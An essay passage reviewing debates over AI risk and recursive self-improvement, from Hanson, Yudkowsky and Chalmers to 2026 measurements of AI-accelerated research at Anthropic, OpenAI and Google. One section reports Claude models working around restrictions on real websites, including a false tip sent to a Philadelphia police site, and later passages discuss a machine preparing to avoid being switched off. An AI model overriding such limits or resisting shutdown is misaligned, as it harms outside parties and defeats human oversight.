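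Most of this is evidence about researchers rather than machines. Learning that experts have no secret rebuttal to an argument removes a reason to doubt it but doesn't show that it is right, and their silence about tool AI doesn't show whether it would work. Karnofsky also had better, technical reasons. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which might make a good agent easier to build than a good tool. He had also learned more about deep learning (training large neural networks), which makes it very hard to see how a program reaches its answers, something he had been counting on being able to do.

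He did not think he had been foolish in 2012, and he acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones, but he still acted on them. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on any of its other causes, though not necessarily by spending more money on it.

### What working systems showed

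Language models have mostly confirmed Hibbard and Loosemore's view that an AI could understand what people mean by happiness. Nobody had to define happiness in code. A model asked how to make everyone happy will write about health, friends and money, and it can explain why a dopamine drip is a terrible idea. Karnofsky was also partly right that friendliness would come with successful engineering, because companies train their models to be helpful and sell them as helpful.

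Understanding has not been enough to make the models stay within limits. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, which *Fortune* covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. A restriction is a very plain statement of what somebody does not want, so the models that worked around one probably did not misunderstand it. It seems that finishing the task influenced their behaviour more than the limit did. That would be the gap Yudkowsky's side had described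 between knowing what people want and caring about it, though getting past a barrier on a website is far less serious than taking over the world.

Tool AI lasted only a few years as the normal way to use a language model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could only answer. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, a small program that prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out, and fed the result back to the model. This was almost exactly the trivial program Tallinn had warned Karnofsky about. It worked badly, but companies soon trained their models to use browsers and write and run code without supervision. Karnofsky had correctly seen that a program's calculations could be separate from its actions. He thought programmers could therefore leave the actions out, but the same separation made it easy for them to add actions later.

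Goertzel was right that people would learn a lot by studying early systems. For example, researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on existing models. They probably would not have found it by working out the theory first, as the Singularity Institute planned to do.

But experiments are only safe while their accidents are small. Some of the actions in Anthropic's report happened during evaluations, so the tests affected other people's websites. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which fits Goertzel's idea of learning from early systems and adjusting. But the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and in a hard takeoff two months might be too long. Goertzel expected humanity to study the results of early experiments and choose the next step together, but so far each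 company has mostly chosen for itself.

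## Economists and philosophers who doubted runaway self-improvement

Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias, thought a hard takeoff very unlikely. He accepted that machines would one day do everything people can, and he expected them to make the economy grow far faster than it ever has. But he did not believe that one AI in one laboratory could overtake the rest of the world before others caught up.

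### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about runaway self-improvement in a long series of posts in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool Corp., that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this.

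The engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to build self-improving tools. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before most of them would use any of these. Hanson thought that if a head start on self-improving tools could let a small team take over the world, Engelbart's team should have had a decent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer, because most tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and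 users.

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor in an industry can pull ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if firms buy from one another, share technical standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. He thought farming and industry had spread to so many people mainly because information leaked, whereas the earliest form of life on Earth had apparently wiped out every other form.

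Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added several of his own, including how differently the competitors are designed and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes how it is built. He said these two, together with the advantage that winners accumulate, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than a team of people with tools, and the two never came much closer to agreeing.

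Hanson's other evidence was the history of economic growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and another speedup of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought this could well happen, most likely through scanned copies of human brains. But the earlier speedups had enriched whole societies rather than a single farm or factory, and he expected the next one to do the same.

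Yudkowsky thought this record was of limited use because the same kind of brain had done the inventing throughout. Engelbart's mouse made its users a little quicker without changing their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own program becomes a better inventor. His main evidence was human evolution. Over several million years our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, and successive increases did not require more and more natural selection. The gain in ability was also more than proportional to the gain in size, since chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours but have not built a civilisation.

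He expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, because steady growth would require a very particular rate of diminishing returns. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away while each neutron led to less than one more on average, but it doubled every two minutes when that average reached 1.0006.

The brain argument shows that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence about speed, because people had modern brains for well over 100,000 years before they had cities, and they developed cities largely by sharing what they learned, which is how Hanson explains most progress. Steady growth is also less delicate than the reactor analogy suggests. Industrial economies have grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, even though each discovery helped people to make the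 next. But Hanson had no example of a tool that could do an inventor's whole job, so he could not use history to rule out runaway self-improvement once somebody made one.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the argument for academic readers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

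1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three allow for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers's time limits are generous enough to fit a 40-year gap between the first AI and AI++, which would not be a hard takeoff, so Hanson could have accepted most of the argument without giving up his own.

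Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that people could eventually copy the workings of a brain. He also argued that evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do the same in less time. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The second premise depends on what he called an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Having children is a method of producing human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since anyone who builds a human-level system that way can improve the learning algorithm or train it for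 longer.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on, even infinitely many generations would add only about 21% in all. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He still leaned towards proportionality, because small differences among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to develop the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

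He tried to avoid relying on a single scale of intelligence, which many critics thought did not exist. His argument needed only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and that correlates with abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. The weaker that correlation, the less interesting the conclusion, since a machine might become a superb programmer and remain mediocre at politics.

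Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent an explosion, for fear that a foreign power would produce one first.

### The symposium

The journal invited replies and received 26, from nine philosophers, eight AI researchers and others, including a physicist, a psychiatrist and Hanson. Chalmers roughly sorted them in his 2012 response.

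| View of an intelligence explosion | Articles | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Frank Tipler |
| Sympathetic | About 11 | Among them Ben Goertzel, Murray Shanahan, and Carl Shulman with Nick Bostrom |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Daniel Dennett, Robin Hanson, Jesse Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | About 7 | Igor Aleksander, Selmer Bringsjord, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen, Drew McDermott, Chris Nunn, Arkady Plotnitsky |

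Six of the eight AI researchers were in the first two rows. The editors chose whom to ask, so this is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, but academics who wrote at length about the idea were more favorable to it than one would expect from its reputation.

Of the seven sceptics who rejected the idea outright, only three engaged with the premises in detail, and several of the others doubted that a machine could be intelligent at all. None of the contributors concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the argument's weakest point. Chalmers called this "a mild disappointment", since he suspected that the whole question might depend on it.

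Hanson made the odd complaint that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but the gap would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse.

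Dennett and McDermott suggested that people had more urgent things to discuss, such as environmental collapse or society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

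The best objection came from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley. If somebody trained a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could use that skill to train an even better one, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10% better than another probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and there is a limit to how much a human brain can absorb. An AI that designs AI has more room for improvement, because it can change the machine as well as instruct it. That is a reason to expect self-improvement to continue for longer, but it does not show how much longer.

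### McDermott and problems that stay hard

Of the contributors, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, dealt most directly with the mathematics of repeated self-improvement. He pointed out that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, if each is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers answered that his argument had already stipulated a minimum improvement at every step. This stipulation keeps the argument valid, but critics can still question whether real machines would keep achieving that minimum, and Chalmers conceded that this was the key issue.

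McDermott's other objection used the theory of computation. Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem very hard to find. For example, there are about 61 quadrillion round trips through 20 towns. Anyone can check in a minute whether a given trip is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but nobody knows a method of finding such a trip that stays quick as the number of towns grows. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, and NP is the class whose answers it can check that quickly. Almost all computer scientists in 2012 believed the two classes were different. The full title of his report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott, 2012), states his conclusion that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

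The result depends on McDermott's definition of an extendible method, which requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but answered that an intelligence explosion does not require P to equal NP. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people cannot solve these problems quickly either. A delivery company, for example, plans good routes through hundreds of stops without proving that they are the shortest. Muehlhauser sent this reply to McDermott, who agreed with it.

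McDermott also doubted, more broadly, that any method could be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that after that he was relying on cleverer systems to invent new methods. This answers the objection by making his argument depend even more on the proportionality thesis.

### Limits, bottlenecks and ideas that get harder to find

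Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, criticised the Singularity on his blog at about the same time. He agreed that computers had been helping to improve computers since the first compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the machine. But he expected every curve that looks exponential to flatten into an S-shape, because computing depends on matter, which nobody can reach faster than light. One reader answered that computers could double in power many more times before coming near the physical limits. Szabo's point is true but has little bearing on whether AI would become powerful enough to defeat people.

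His argument from specialisation was more original. Modern economies depend on extreme division of labour, and machines had taken over human skills one at a time, beginning with arithmetic. He thought that even if general intelligence existed, specialised machines would easily beat it in the marketplace. He was mostly wrong. A calculator still beats a language model at long division, but a general model can use a calculator, and companies now sell the same general models to programmers, lawyers and mathematicians.

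Szabo also said that machine learning works only as well as the learner's simulation of the world. A program can evolve new electronic circuits because another program can easily test them, but few parts of life are so easy to simulate. He therefore expected much greater improvement in some areas than in others. This has held up well, as AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

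In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published an essay called "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment, and that most of what a person can do comes from civilisation: language, books, tools and other people. He said a single brain cannot design a better brain, and he did not expect a single AI to do so either. He also pointed out that science has always improved itself, since scientists use its results to do more research. The number of scientists had grown exponentially, he said, but progress had stayed roughly steady because each field gets harder and researchers spend more time keeping up with one another.

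Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees raised in human civilisation still do not become scientists, so something in the brain must matter a great deal. Both he and Chollet had a point. Civilisation explains why no lone genius has ever taken over the world, but modern AI systems have been trained on much of its writing. Chollet cited mathematics as an example of steady progress, but in 2026 AI solved several famous mathematical problems within a few months.

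The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave the growth assumptions the attention that Chalmers had wanted. He accepted that machines might approach human intelligence, but denied that anybody had given good reasons to expect very fast growth to continue until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compared this to a famous 1960 paper that extended the trend in world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026, a year in which the actual population was about eight billion.

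His main reason for doubt was that good ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

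Thorstad also stressed bottlenecks. If a process has ten equal parts and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. An AI might think of a new chip in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factory to make it. Finally, he pointed out that exponential increases in computing power had produced only steady gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

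He thought Chalmers's example of Turing proved very little. Turing was working at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

These are good reasons not to assume that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they do not show that it won't. The history of chips could support either side. Each doubling of chip density was much harder than the last, but the doublings kept coming at about the same rate because the industry hired more researchers. Thorstad answered that ideas get harder to find whoever is looking for them. That is true, but human researchers take decades to raise and educate, while a company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as it can afford to run. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than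 the difficulty of making progress.

### The ratio that decides it

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Take the example that Sotala borrowed from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which the first generation of AI takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Now let the ratio vary. If each generation takes *r* times as long as the last, then the first *n* generations take

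2 + 2*r* + 2*r*² + … + 2*r*ⁿ⁻¹ = 2(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) years,

or simply 2*n* years if *r* is exactly 1.

| Each generation takes | *r* | Length of the tenth | First ten together | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 0.5 | 34 hours | Just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% less time | 0.9 | 9 months | 13 years | 20 years |
| Equally long | 1 | 2 years | 20 years | No limit |
| 25% longer | 1.25 | 15 years | About 66.5 years | No limit |

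If each generation thinks twice as fast as the last, *r* is 0.5 when every design takes the same amount of thought, and 1 when each design takes twice as much thought as the one before. If each takes two and a half times as much, *r* is 1.25, and a grandchild of the first programmers might see the tenth generation. So Yudkowsky and Thorstad could agree that AI will design AI and keep getting faster, and that ideas get harder to find, yet still expect very different futures.

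The ratio could change over time. It could be 0.5 for five generations and then rise above 1 when the researchers run short of electricity or good ideas, which is roughly what Thorstad would expect. The calculation also leaves out how much better each generation is, and whether it describes one company or the whole world. Hanson could accept a ratio well below 1 for the world economy, but he objected to the idea that a single project would have such a ratio while everybody else's stayed near 1.

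### AI research with AI researchers

Until recently, AI did too little of the work for anyone to measure anything like this ratio, but by 2026 it was doing a good deal. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer described asking an ordinary commercial AI to train the largest language model it could. After a single prompt, the AI trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several. The model was not very good because he had so little computing power to give it. Conitzer now considered recursive self-improvement a real possibility, though he allowed that it might fizzle out.

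The most detailed outside study comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

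METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, added that the researchers were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Thorstad's argument would lead one to expect the opposite at this stage, though he never said when the bottlenecks would appear.

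The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to take a lot on trust.

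In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user found that the published points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump from building a bigger model would not be a feedback loop, but some acceleration would remain. Whether progress is speeding up can also depend on how one measures intelligence, a problem Chalmers foresaw in 2010. Here, "twice as fast" means twice as many points on this particular index.

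Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked out what a doubling in the pace of progress would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). An AI's overall ability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the company uses it. If computing power grows at its usual rate while progress doubles, efficiency must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving efficiency takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in efficiency rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour by four to nine. Good ideas have also been getting harder to find at the faster pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

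Cotra's calculation includes diminishing returns and a bottleneck but still ends in acceleration. Multiplying research labour by ten only doubled the rate of progress, so the next doubling may need a much larger increase. Cotra argued that better AI would supply it, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If you put METR's range into the two-year example and assume that every generation speeds up by the same factor, the explosion arrives after about three years at a factor of 2.9, seven years at 1.4 and 22 years at 1.1. Thorstad criticised that assumption in Chalmers's argument, since one year of good progress does not show that the next ten will be like it.

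METR and Anthropic also disagreed about when Anthropic reached the danger threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have reached its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

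In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If a company automates monitoring but still needs people to write the serving code, that code will soon limit how fast the company can move.

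The other evidence is a record of how well OpenAI's models, before any training as assistants, predict text they have not seen. Jakub Pachocki published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) because he thought the companies needed a shared measure on which to base safety limits. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

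AI need not have caused this striking change. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong user suggested that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had been out of reach. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten again. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

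Other measures of OpenAI's progress do not show the same break. METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use long answers, so one that is much better at predicting the next word may not be correspondingly better at a task that takes thousands of words of reasoning. If this hypothesis is correct, the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much faster OpenAI's finished systems are improving.

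Google DeepMind seemed at first to be the exception. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (*Decrypt*, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and better organisation. But at the end of November, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in *The News International*, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A good deal may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the phrase more loosely than the company's researchers had in the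 October report, which did give figures.

### What each of them got right

The evidence fits Yudkowsky's idea of recursion better than Hanson's comparison with Engelbart. Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically better at improving its tools, but AI does seem to be doing that for Anthropic. Hanson asked in 2008 why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than people with tools, and the answer seems to be that an AI can do part of the inventor's own work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. Anyone whose confidence depended on such limits should now be less confident.

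Hanson was closer to right about almost everything else in the process. Large companies spent enormous sums on computers, hired thousands of people and combined many separate improvements, and several of them had leading models at the same time in late 2026. No small team got far ahead of everyone else by finding a few deep insights. The acceleration that METR measured took place over a year, with people still involved in most of the work. The redactions in its report also fit Hanson's view, because Anthropic would have no reason to hide its methods if competitors could not use them to catch up.

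Leaks and shared methods keep one company from getting far ahead of the others, but if all the companies speed up together, the public has no more time to respond than it would with a single leader. Hanson's list of factors was about whether one competitor would dominate the rest. With a ratio below 1 across the whole industry, power could remain spread among several firms, and they could still build machines that none of them understood.

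Conitzer also quoted Anthropic's own staff, who said that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. These bottlenecks are a good reason to expect medicine and politics to change more slowly than software. They are less reassuring about an AI that wants to avoid being switched off, because it would not have to wait for a drug trial or an election.

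## Philosophers and skeptics who thought machine intelligence impossible or remote

Hanson expected machines to do everything people can, and even Thorstad accepted that they might approach human intelligence. But many philosophers and skeptics denied step 1 of the risk argument, that human-level AI is possible, or thought such AI so remote that nobody needed to worry about it.

These critics made four claims, often without distinguishing them. The first is that a computer cannot have a mind, however well it performs. The second is that thinking requires a living body. The third is that "general intelligence" is not a real quantity, so no machine could have more of it than people do. The fourth is that human-level AI may be possible but is centuries away. The claims have different consequences. A machine might still defeat everyone without having a mind, but if human-level AI is centuries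 away, there is plenty of time to prepare.

Massimo Pigliucci, the philosopher who co-hosted *Rationally Speaking*, used some version of all four in 2009 and 2010.

### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine minds in 1980. He imagined a program that converses in Chinese as well as a native speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a printout of the program's instructions. People pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are excellent, but he has no idea what the conversation is about. Searle concluded that a computer running the program would not understand Chinese either, because he is doing everything the computer would do.

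Some critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) pointed out that the argument rests on an intuition that following rules cannot amount to understanding, so it does little to persuade anyone who lacks that intuition. The paper also noted that Searle set no limit on what a machine could do, since his thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

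They drew some testable predictions from Searle's remarks anyway. AI programs of his day manipulated symbols with labels such as "red" and "block", and he thought the labels misled programmers into crediting the programs with concepts they did not have. One prediction was that this approach would fail to produce general intelligence, and it did fail. Another was that a team building with brain-like parts should beat an equally good team writing software, if brains understand and ordinary programs don't, and if understanding makes it easier to behave intelligently. In 2014 it was too early to tell, but by 2026 software on ordinary chips was far ahead. The leading programs were neural networks, which loosely imitate nerve cells, but Searle had also denied that simulating a brain's nerve cells would produce understanding.

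The philosopher J. R. Lucas did argue, in 1961, that no machine could perform as well as a human mathematician. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, and Lucas held that a person can see that the sentence is true. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that Lucas tacitly assumed a working program is a perfectly consistent system that has derived everything its rules imply. A real program can guess, make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do. Like McDermott's objection about problems that stay hard, the theorem probably applies to people as much as to machines.

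### Pigliucci hears Chalmers speak

In New York in 2009, Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the three-premise argument for an intelligence explosion, and he wrote a blog post about it the next day. The post was very rude and included a joke about Chalmers's haircut, but it also contained several objections.

Pigliucci understood Chalmers to be extrapolating from the growth of computing power to an intelligence explosion. He said extrapolation is a poor way to make predictions unless you know what causes the trend, and nobody knew what causes intelligence. Chalmers denied extrapolating anything. Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers did not define his terms, gave no positive reasons for his premises, and protected them with the phrase "absent defeaters", which seemed to reduce the argument to "X is true unless something proves it false".

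The demands for definitions and reasons were fair, and Chalmers's 2010 article supplied both. The complaint about defeaters was weaker, because a prediction that allows for exceptions is still useful if the exceptions are rare, as when a doctor says that a patient will recover barring complications.

Pigliucci argued that AI researchers had little to show for decades of work, probably because human intelligence "may not be algorithmic", at least in the way computer programs are. He added that machines with far more computing power than a human mind already existed but were nowhere near intelligent. In a footnote he denied appealing to anything mystical. He thought that intelligence came from a physical brain but that brains were not much like computers.

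When a reader pressed him, Pigliucci gave examples of things he understood but doubted were computable, including his taste in art and his attraction to some women and not others. He also said that if computing power were intelligence, Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would be vastly more intelligent than Garry Kasparov. This is a good argument against equating computing power with intelligence, but it does not show that no program could be intelligent. His premise that Deep Blue had far more computing power than Kasparov's brain was also uncertain, because nobody knew how much computing a brain does.

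The examples about taste rest on the mistaken assumption that a programmer must know the rules for what people find beautiful. People cannot write those rules down, but a neural network learns from examples, so its programmers do not need to know them. Pigliucci was right that an intelligent program is difficult to write by hand, but companies avoided that difficulty by training neural networks instead.

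He also thought people could simply unplug a dangerous machine. That works if the machine has not prepared for it and nobody depends on the machine running. The fourth step of the risk argument gives a reason why a capable machine would prepare.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky debated the Singularity on the video site Bloggingheads.tv in 2010. Volunteers later transcribed the debate, and MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced the transcript. *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), a reply to Pigliucci by the pseudonymous blogger Disagreeable Me, quotes his main argument from it. Pigliucci said that scientists understand photosynthesis very well and can simulate its chemical reactions on a computer, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar". He thought the mind might be similar. Its logical structure might matter less than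 the physical material that carries it out, in which case a computer could copy a brain's structure and still lack what the brain produces.

Yudkowsky replied that whether a simulation does the real thing depends on the product. A simulated plant makes only simulated sugar, but a simulated calculator that adds 2 and 2 gets a real 4. He thought intelligence was like arithmetic, so a machine that can solve problems across a wide enough range of subjects is intelligent, and it makes no sense to say that it is only simulating intelligence. Pigliucci answered that it might be, because in every known case intelligence came together with consciousness, and nobody knew how brains produce consciousness.

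Viewers on LessWrong found the exchange frustrating. One thought the sugar analogy made sense for consciousness but was silly for intelligence, and complained that Pigliucci kept applying it to both. Yudkowsky would explain why it failed for intelligence, and then they would repeat the same argument. The viewer wished Yudkowsky had forced Pigliucci to separate the two.

Another viewer suggested a way to defend the appeal to biology, and this version of Pigliucci's position is the clearest about what machines would fail to do. If carbon molecules could perform some kind of computation that silicon can imitate only very slowly, an artificial brain might be possible in principle but impractical. Quantum computers show that different hardware can make an enormous difference to speed. But the viewer called the case "feeble" because the brain looked like an ordinary neural network.

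The blogger Disagreeable Me tried to finish the argument from Yudkowsky's side, reasoning that brains are physical objects and physical laws are mathematical. If a computer can calculate what those laws imply, it can simulate a brain, and the simulation will behave as the brain does. Disagreeable Me admitted that some physical laws might not be computable, but thought they could at least be approximated. The reasoning so far is sound if its assumptions are true. Disagreeable Me then argued that evolution had no need to add consciousness to a brain that already behaved correctly, so consciousness probably comes with the behaviour. One reader objected that evolution produces many side effects, and that consciousness might merely have been the easiest way to make a clever animal, even if a clever machine could do without it.

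Another reader asked whether Pigliucci thought a computer could behave like a human brain. If so, the reader could not see why biology mattered, since the computer could do anything people can, including design AI. Disagreeable Me took Pigliucci to be agnostic about behaviour and mainly interested in consciousness. The arguments do not seem to have softened Pigliucci's view, as Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, still classed the Singularity as "borderline pseudoscience".

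### Why competence is enough

The risk argument depends on a machine being able to outwit people, whether or not it is conscious. Suppose two machines respond identically to everything that happens to them, but only one is conscious. They would send the same emails, write the same code and build the same factories, so people would have the same reason to fear both.

Debaters had distinguished machine consciousness from machine intelligence before 2010. In November 2006 the computer scientist David Gelernter and Ray Kurzweil argued at MIT over whether people could build conscious machines or only "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'", in the words of KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). The zombies were meant to be the lesser possibility, but the argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous doesn't require the AI to be conscious. A writer in Skeptic magazine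 similarly insisted that even a "superdupercomputer" would not produce a single conscious being. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the computer could take over a power grid.

Pigliucci's doubts about machine consciousness were a reason not to worry only if a machine had to be conscious to be competent enough to be dangerous. That premise was not absurd in 2010, when every known being with general intelligence was conscious. But all of them were human, and a single species cannot show which of its features intelligence requires. Machines have since become competent at much intellectual work. Either that work does not require consciousness or the machines are conscious, and the objection fails in both cases.

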